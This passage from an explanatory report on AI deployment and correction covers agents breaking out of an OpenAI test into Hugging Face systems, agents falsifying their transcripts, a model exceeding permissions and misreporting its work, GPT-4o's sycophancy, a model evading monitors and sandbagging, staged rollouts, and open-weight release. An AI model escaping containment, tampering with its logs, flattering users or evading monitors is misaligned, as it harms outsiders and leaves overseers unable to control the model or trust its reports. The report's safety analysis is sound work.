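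Shutting down the model took longer than "internal only" suggests. OpenAI began stopping the test within hours of its investigation. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but it then found one more copy in light use and shut that down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It also moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

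Much of the technical damage could be repaired. OpenAI deleted the accounts that agents had created, rebuilt the affected computers and removed the software through which the agents had escaped. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, which made the old ones useless. But the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and read a limited amount of other internal data, and one agent had copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Those exposures were harder to correct, because deleting a copied file doesn't show its owner who has already read it.

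OpenAI protected its public products better than its internal tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. A developer has to remove a model's own restraints to learn what it is capable of, but that is no reason to test it without external monitors.

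METR found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so those transcripts misrepresented what the agents had done. All the cases it saw were small in scale. A developer that relies on an agent's own log to work out what to undo may be misled unless the log is protected from tampering.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious alerts page security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

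### A release that OpenAI called off

Companies catch some mistakes before release, when correcting them only delays the launch. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it dropped the plan after internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*).

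No customer had built anything on the model, so OpenAI didn't have to move anyone to a replacement or correct outside records. It lost a launch date and some of the value of the training. If it had found the same fault a month after release, it would have faced the same problems as the refund company, with a model that was also inclined to misreport what it had done.

The fault appears to be a side effect of an improvement. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measures. GPT-6.1 Astra is a different model from the one OpenAI paused in the summer, but it also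 tended to exceed its permissions, which lends some weight to Mowshowitz's objection.

The version was still unreleased when Origo reported on it in October, and OpenAI may use its base model for further training. If the fault arose in fine-tuning, developers can get rid of it by starting again from the base model, but if it arose in pre-training, the base model will have it too.

### Which rules reach internal use

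Governments have mostly written AI rules for products that a company sells or releases. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use. Kwon and Casper examined more closely whether regulators could enforce such a reading, using four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. Of these, New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and the federal bill was only a proposal.

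| Rules | How they reach internal use | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Appear to cover systems that a company puts into service for its "own use"; signatories to the code report serious incidents throughout a model's life | Detailed model reports fall due only when a company places a model on the market; the company judges which changes call for reassessment |
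| California's SB 53 | Large developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" internal use; the state receives summaries without the test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same duties, with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | The same undefined term; no protection for whistleblowers; applies only to models with a link to New York |
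| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Officials could request code, training data and weights | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves its developer's custody |

Kwon and Casper mainly worry that regulators can't see what they are supposed to regulate. Outsiders complain about public models, report on them and study them, but an internal model gets none of this attention unless something goes badly wrong. Under the federal proposal, officials could demand documents from a developer, but they would first have to know that it had a model worth asking about. Internal models also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January, adjust it every day in February and have a substantially different model by March, without any single change being large enough to disclose.

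In the Hugging Face incident, agents first reached the internet on 26 May through the weakness they later shared, and the break-in began 46 days later, on 11 July. A quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the damage. Stricter rules would have drawbacks too. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that research and operational use overlap in these companies, so a badly drawn line between the two could burden legitimate research.

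Outside investigators currently depend on the developer's goodwill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Its team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but say some of their judgement calls were affected by concern, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

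## Releasing a model to users in stages

Some of a model's faults will appear only when the public starts using it. A company's own staff mostly ask for code and research, while members of the public also ask about rashes, divorces and homework. A developer can limit the damage with a staged rollout, giving the model to a growing share or a wider class of users and checking the results before each step. If a check fails, the developer has fewer people to move back to the old model and less damage to repair than if it had released the model to everyone at once.

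### How to run a rollout

The developer first chooses who gets the model. A random sample of users is best for finding faults in ordinary use, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts with unusual questions. If a mistake could be expensive, the first users should be people who would notice it and could absorb the loss. The refund company might start with two shops whose accountants agree to check the model's decisions. Some comparable users should stay on the old model, so that the developer can tell whether a problem comes from the new model or from an unusual week.

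Before anyone gets access, the developer writes down which signals will stop the rollout. Each signal needs a measurement, a threshold and a named person with the authority to act on it. The refund company could check 200 randomly chosen refunds against the carriers' delivery records and halt if any of them looks improper. Since 1.5% of the model's refunds were improper, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. The company should choose the threshold before it announces a launch date, because after that its managers will be inclined to find innocent explanations for odd results.

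The developer then keeps the group at that size for a while. Rare faults take many conversations to find, so heavy traffic helps, but slow faults take many days to appear even with heavy traffic. To find a fault that shows up in a shop's monthly accounts, the developer has to wait more than a month, however many shops take part.

If nothing goes wrong, the developer widens access in steps, perhaps to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone. It repeats the checks at each step, because new users bring new requests, and it keeps the old version ready until the last waiting period is over.

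### Share, partner or capability

A developer can stage a release by share of users, by trusted partner or by capability. A trusted partner is an organisation that the developer has vetted and can hold to a contract. Staging by capability means giving many people the model but switching off some of its abilities, or sending certain requests to a weaker model.

| Staging by | Limits | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
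|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | How many people a fault can reach | Common faults in ordinary use | Slow faults, and faults that people exploit only once word spreads |
| Trusted partner | Who has the model and what they use it for | Faults in specialised work, which experts can recognise | Faults in uses the partners don't have |
| Capability | How much damage the model can do | Faults in the abilities left on | Faults in the abilities held back |

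Only staging by share, in which the developer releases the model to a percentage of all users, gives the developer a random sample, which the statistics below assume. With other kinds of staging, the early users may not be representative. For example, a hundred banks may test a model thoroughly without learning how it talks to a lonely teenager.

### What a clean trial shows

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no instance of it is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n conversations without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, a trial of 100,000 conversations with no failures can't rule out a fault that occurs up to three times in every 100,000.

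A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000 conversations. The developer would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 30 million if users and monitors recognise only one instance in ten. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce the fault about 1,000 times daily.

Releasing a model to a small share of users reduces the number of times a rare fault occurs mainly after the developer discovers it. Suppose a service handles 1 billion conversations a day, and a fault that occurs once per million conversations takes about 30 million conversations to discover. The developer would reach that number in three days at a 1% release and in 43 minutes at full release. The fault would occur about 30 times before discovery in both cases, because the chance of discovery depends on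 the number of conversations. If the developer then needs two days to confirm the fault and roll the model back, the fault would occur another 20 times at 1% and another 2,000 times at full release.

Most faults exist in the old model too, so the developer has to detect a change in their frequency, which takes more data than noticing a new fault. If a fault's rate doubled from 1 to 2 in every 100,000 conversations, a trial would need about 2.4 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

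### Forecasting faults that the trial was too small to show

Counting failures in a test wastes information because a model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that got a safe answer might get a dangerous one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that each query in a small test would produce a given bad answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extend the trend to many more queries than it has tested.

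Suppose a query has probability 10^−k of producing a bad answer. In this method, k for the worst query shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. If a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that k is 5 at the cut-off for the worst 1 in 100 and 3 at the cut-off for the worst 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.6. So k should be 1.8 for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 1.08 for the worst 1 in 100,000. The test would almost certainly produce no bad answers, but the developer should expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a bad answer about 8% of the time (10^−1.08).

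Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

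They also tested for alignment mistakes. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give a health or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy its own weights elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases a developer would care about most, where no instructions in the small test had tipped the model towards the bad answer, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it has real tools.

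The forecasts depend on the ten worst queries in the test, so an unlucky sample can distort them. They also assume that users will keep asking the same kinds of questions, but people adapt to a new model, and attackers do so deliberately. Jones and colleagues suggest running the method on live traffic, which would reduce this problem. A developer could then use near misses among the first 1% of users to forecast what would happen if everyone had the model.

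OpenAI's simulated deployments deal with unrepresentative queries more directly, by replaying real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that across about 1.3 million conversations, forecasts of how often a fault would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it would miss the one-in-a-million fault. Williams and colleagues found that for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as before. The simulation did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold.

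A developer can also use a simulation to decide when to stop the first stage. If the simulation predicts a fault in 2 of every 100,000 replies and the first users see it in 10 of every 100,000, either the model or the simulation is worse than the developer thought, and either is a reason to wait. However, the simulation replays only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a model affects someone who talks to it every day for a month.

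### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but the model it released flattered users. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new model agreed too readily, validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

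The new version of GPT-4o generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy (flattery), and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. OpenAI gave the standard and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' doubts and released the new version.

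OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of this behavior. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

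D was about three days and U about two, both fast for a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI could act quickly because it hosted the model and still had the old version, but it couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's advice.

The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the trial and had just added the same kind of signal to training, so the trial partly checked whether training had worked. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Keeping the new model at a small share of users for longer might have helped, because complaints could have arrived while most users still had the old model.

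OpenAI also acknowledged, in a passage of its first statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. After the rollback it promised several changes:

- It would treat faults of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the evidence was only a tester's impression.
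- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other tests and A/B trials.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing before any user got a model.
- For some releases it would add an "alpha" stage for users who volunteered to give direct feedback.
- It would check more closely whether models followed its published description of how they should behave.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

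Letting an impression block a launch is the hardest of these to keep to. Testers often feel that a new model is slightly off, perhaps usually because they aren't used to it yet. A company that stops for every such doubt will release very little, so it needs a quick way to check doubts by measurement. Here, graders could have counted how often the old and new models praised bad plans that users described in a few hundred conversations.

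### Staging the most capable models

Developers also release a model in stages when they worry about what people could do with it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It published two larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI released the weights at each stage, it could withhold larger versions but could not recall those it had published. A developer can now offer a hosted preview before publishing any weights.

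Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in stages. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work. This was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction. According to 9to5Mac (2026), the company expanded the programme in June to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It chose partners whose software many people rely on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

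Meanwhile Anthropic worked on the safeguards a public release would need. In a statement Willison quotes, it said it planned to try new ones first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would carry less risk. A developer can thus stage its safeguards separately from its models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use, but later suspended it. Partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When a Fable 5 user asks a sensitive question about cybersecurity, the service passes the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

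Anthropic moved from a few partners to general release in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says its main advance in that time was in cyber safeguards. The partners could tell Anthropic a lot about how the model attacks and repairs software, but little about how it treats someone who wants reassurance, because they had agreed not to use the model for that. Anthropic's best evidence on alignment mistakes came from its own staff.

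OpenAI combined all three kinds of staging for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, and said the company had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen protections. The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "over the coming days". Large companies had to switch the model on for their own staff, so they could wait.

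OpenAI also released the model's abilities in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the version released in September helps with tasks such as reviewing and repairing code but refuses to write working attacks on security flaws. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend it to more defenders later.

OpenAI has reported specific results from the internal stage. It built a new test from the hardest tasks in the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a model taking it could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. In the runs that most resembled the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra was flagged for serious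 misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. These are OpenAI's own tests, and Mowshowitz's objection to patching also applies to them, since OpenAI later cancelled the successor model over the same kind of fault.

During the public stages, OpenAI monitors every use in which Astra operates tools. Classifiers, which are smaller automated checks, examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while in other companies' software the task stops. OpenAI expects some false alarms, including in work unrelated to security. This monitoring would probably not have caught the GPT-4o fault, because flattery is not an unauthorised action.

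### Where staging falls short

Some faults take longer to appear than any stage lasts. A model that slowly makes people more dependent on it, or less willing to hear disagreement, may do no visible harm in the first week. Testing it on a million people for a week won't show what it does to one person over a year. A developer can keep a small random group on the old model for months after everyone else has moved, and compare the two groups. This reveals slow faults but doesn't prevent them, because most users already have the new model by then. The alternative is to make most users wait months for the new model, and Astra's schedule was measured in days.

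Other faults occur more often when more people have the model. In the refund case, nobody will post a tip about persistence on a forum if it works at only two shops out of four hundred. Once it works everywhere, the tip is worth posting, and a fault that was rare in the trial becomes common.

The model's uses may also keep changing after the last stage. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) updated the model's safety documentation to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that runs all day can make mistakes that a chatbot cannot, so results from the earlier stages only partly apply to it. A developer should treat a new product built on an old model as another release, with its own first group and stop signals.

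Models that recognise tests are less of a problem for a staged rollout than for laboratory tests, because the users and their tasks are real. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly all the items from standard benchmarks. It would therefore be hard for a model to hide a fault by behaving differently in a small trial than in a full release, unless the developer revealed which was which, for instance through special instructions for the first users. But a small stage could still miss a model that misbehaves only when an unusually good opportunity arises, even if the model cannot tell the stages apart, because no such opportunity might arise during that stage.

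Hidden misbehaviour would also have to get past the monitors, and Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to behave this way, and that Astra breaks fewer restrictions than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. Still, a first stage with no detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the monitors are easier to evade.

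Competition pushes developers to shorten the stages. Waiting another month may quickly lose them customers to a rival, whereas the fault that the wait would have revealed may not exist. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and the company announced Astra as better than Anthropic's best models. That doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried, and it had delayed the model over the summer for safety reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a short stage ended because the developer had learned what it needed or because a competitor had launched something. They could if developers published, before each release, each stage's minimum length and what result would stop it.

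## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

In a staged rollout the developer keeps the weights, so it can stop the model at any stage. It can no longer do so once it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When OpenAI learned that its April update of GPT-4o was flattering users, it went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with the new model gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights.

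### Why a developer cannot take weights back

Suppose the refund company had published its model and discovered the improper refunds six weeks later. By then the file would be on many computers unknown to the company, because people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face, store them, upload them elsewhere and build them into products. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month, or roughly 100,000 a day. At that rate, if a developer took three days to recognise a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model would already have been downloaded 300,000 times. Many of these downloads would be automated systems fetching the same file again, but anyone who kept a copy could still make more.

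A company that wanted to withdraw published weights would probably start by deleting the download page, which would stop new downloads from that page but wouldn't remove existing copies. It might then change the licence, but the new terms would bind only people who download the model after the change, and earlier users can usually rely on the terms they accepted. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

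Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without monitoring or filters, which are separate programs that run between the user and a hosted model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to bypass because it changes the weights, but further training can remove the refusals. Some developers also train models to resist such changes, but *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that a few dozen training examples can undo current versions of this protection within minutes. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

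Taking down a model's weights achieves little once people have copies, as a Microsoft research team found in April 2024. It published a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and removed them within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the models re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where others could still get them. The team had found only a gap in its testing, so people with copies had little reason to delete them.

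Removing a model still does some good. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner.

### Which mistakes users can still correct

Most research on open weights deals with misuse, where pessimistic conclusions are justified because someone who strips out a model's refusals to write malware will never install a patch. Most users don't want a model with an alignment mistake, however. The developer can publish a corrected version, and users can install it, retrain their own copy or put a filter around it, but nobody can make them. U therefore varies between users, depending on whether they hear about the fault and whether fixing it is worth the trouble.

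| Fault in a published model | Who bears the harm | What users are likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| It approves improper refunds | The shop that runs it | Install a correction, if it is cheap enough |
| It flatters people | Its users, who tend to enjoy it | Keep it, or go back to it if the new version seems cold |
| It works around restrictions on other people's computers | Outsiders | Correct it if customers, insurers or courts press them to |
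| It misreports its own work | The person relying on the work | Nothing, until someone else discovers the fault |

Even the refund fault might go uncorrected for months. It cost the shops $18,000 a week in total, or $45 each if there were 400 of them, so a shop that paid an engineer $1,000 to install the corrected version would need about 22 weeks to recover the money. A company that hosts the model for the shops can install the corrected version once for all of them.

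Correcting the original model also doesn't correct its variants. People fine-tune published models, merge them with others and compress them to run on cheaper machines, and each variant keeps the fault until its maker repeats the correction. Some makers will have moved on to other projects. Models trained on the faulty model's output may also pick up some of its behavior.

Users can also introduce new faults. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes weakened its safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. The developer's tests are therefore weak evidence about the versions people actually use.

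Researchers are developing ways to trace these versions. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. The UK AI Security Institute compares such methods to fingerprinting, which a careful criminal can evade, but the maker of an innocent variant has no reason to evade tracing. A developer that discovered an alignment mistake could use these methods to find affected variants and warn their maintainers. This would be much less useful against misuse.

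A developer can also make a correction easier to adopt. It can publish the new weights in every format it used for the old ones, so that users only have to swap a file. It can describe the fault plainly and ask hosting sites to attach a warning to the old version. These steps take little work compared with training a model, and they work best if the developer prepares them before it first publishes the weights.

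### Protections that survive publication

A developer can't add safeguards to copies of a model it doesn't control, so it has to build them into the weights before publishing. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff reviewed the available methods, and their best guess was that two matter most: curating the training data so that the model never learns dangerous things, and giving auditors full access to the weights before the developer decides whether to publish.

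The best-known test of data curation is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from the institute, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out documents related to biological threats. Then, acting as attackers, they fine-tuned the models on such documents to restore the knowledge. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The institute describes the filtering as over ten times as effective as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

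Filtering dangerous material out of training data gives only limited protection. A model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. OpenAI also tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another did not. An attacker may be able to run thousands of steps of fine-tuning in minutes for tens of dollars. Collecting the dangerous documents may be harder, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

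Defences added after training have done worse. Their inventors often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer should therefore wait for an outside team to attack a defence before relying on it when deciding whether to publish.

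These protections do little about alignment mistakes. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it does not have lasting effects on simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. An alignment mistake is a tendency, and developers cannot filter out every example from which a model might learn to flatter. Resistance to tampering could make matters worse, because if a developer made its model's habits hard to retrain, honest users would also struggle to correct the bad ones. Existing methods mostly target particular dangerous knowledge, so this would become a problem only if developers started to lock in behaviour too.

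A developer can use full-access audits to learn how dangerous a published model could become. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and puzzles from hacking competitions. The trained model was less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. At the biological tasks, it was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of publishing. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

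Such an audit covers the attacks the auditors thought of, using the techniques available at the time, but copies of the weights will still exist when better techniques arrive. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning or longer reasoning can already raise a model's abilities well above the level its developer advertised.

Developers could run a similar test for alignment mistakes by fine-tuning the model for ordinary purposes, such as tutoring or customer service, and checking which unwanted behaviors appeared or got worse. If fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples made the model ignore its instructions, the developer could expect many users to cause the same problem by accident.

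### The case for publishing

Publishing weights also has benefits, some of which help people correct mistakes. Anyone who holds the weights can examine the model's internal workings, alter it and run it as often as they like without asking permission. Casper and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the best available. Publishing can therefore shorten D even though the developer no longer controls U. A developer's hosted models often share training data and methods with its published ones, so when outsiders find a fault in a published model, the developer may be able to correct the same fault in its hosted models.

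Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's work. A company may change or retire a hosted model within a month of a researcher reporting a fault in it. If the weights are published, another team can still run the same model on the same prompts.

Publishing weights also gives users some security, because a hosted model can refuse a task or become unavailable. Mistral, a French company that publishes most of its leading models, argues that losing access to a model while responding to a security incident can itself be a critical security risk. Refusals can also hinder people who defend software. In one test, a model has to reproduce a real security flaw and then repair it. Mistral Large 4, the company's newest model, scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they declined tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese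 open models in independent tests* (2026).

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. Supporters have since become more insistent. In October 2026, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said, "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist" (CNA, *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, 2026).

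One argument against publishing weights is that a developer can get much of the scientific benefit by giving them to vetted researchers under contract. But the developer then decides who the researchers are and what they may publish. OpenAI, for example, could redact METR's report on its agents. People the developer would never have invited may look for faults where invited researchers don't. The disagreement is partly about how many faults these people find and partly about whether anyone can still use what they learn. A developer can also get some of the benefit by publishing an older or smaller model with the same training history as its best one.

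Supporters of publication can also point out that one more open model changes little if equally capable ones are already available. This argument is fairly strong for misuse, because an attacker can choose the best model available and gains nothing from a weaker one. It is weaker for alignment mistakes, because a new model has its own faults, and they reach everyone who chooses it, whether or not it is the most capable. The damage depends on how many people adopt the model and what they let it do.

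### Mistral Large 4: a preview, then the weights

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer can first host the model for a while, when it can still shut it down. Mistral did this with Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights. On 6 October 2026 it opened a hosted preview and promised the weights by the end of the month. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* (2026) gives 27 October as the planned date. During the preview, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and public authorities tried to find weaknesses in a version with lighter moderation and fuller hacking abilities.

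The preview gave outsiders time to test Mistral's model. While the weights were still private, Tom's Hardware reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model 38 on its general index, behind at least five open-weight Chinese models that scored between 39 and 46. On that measure, the model would add little to what a misuser could already download. It was stronger in cybersecurity, where Artificial Analysis expected it to rank among the top three open-weight models once it was published.

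Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days after the date in CNA's report but within the company's own deadline. For the 23 days before that, it could have withdrawn the model or cancelled publication. Stock told CNA that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He also presented this as a protection for users whom a provider might cut off.

ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (2026) reported that Mistral was still training the model when the preview began. Training continued for three more weeks, so the published model was not quite the one people had tested. Over that time, its score on a test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%, according to Mistral, which says feedback from the preview helped it improve the model. But a model that improves that much may also have changed in ways nobody was looking for, and any fault that arose in the last days of training had almost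 no chance to appear in hosted use before the weights were published. The GPT-4o episode also began with an update that had done well in tests. A developer can ensure that the published model is the one people tested by freezing the weights and hosting that exact version for a fixed period before publishing them, restarting the period after any further training.

The best reason for more time was that the model had already tried to go beyond its testing environment. Stock told Reuters about the attempts and said that software had contained them. That software was separate from the model, so Mistral could keep running it around its own preview, but people who download the weights choose their own containment. An organisation that uses the model for security work, with permission to run commands on its own network, might not think to add the same protection.

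Mistral's main published safety figure is the model's refusal rate for malicious cyber requests. It was 96.6%, up from about 95% in the preview and the highest Mistral measured among open models. The figure applies to the model as Mistral published it, before anyone has fine-tuned it, and doesn't measure how often the model will exceed its permissions while doing legitimate work. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral acknowledges the model could make real attacks easier and has adapted its safeguards.

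Mistral has kept some influence over the published model. The news.at article reports that people may adapt it and use it commercially, but need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Many people will probably use it through such a service, because the instructions published with the model all assume eight graphics processors, which few individuals own. If Mistral discovered an alignment mistake, it would know which licensed services to contact, and it could make installing corrections a condition of the licence. This would not cover organisations that run the model privately or anyone who ignores the licence, but a few large services might account for much of the model's use.

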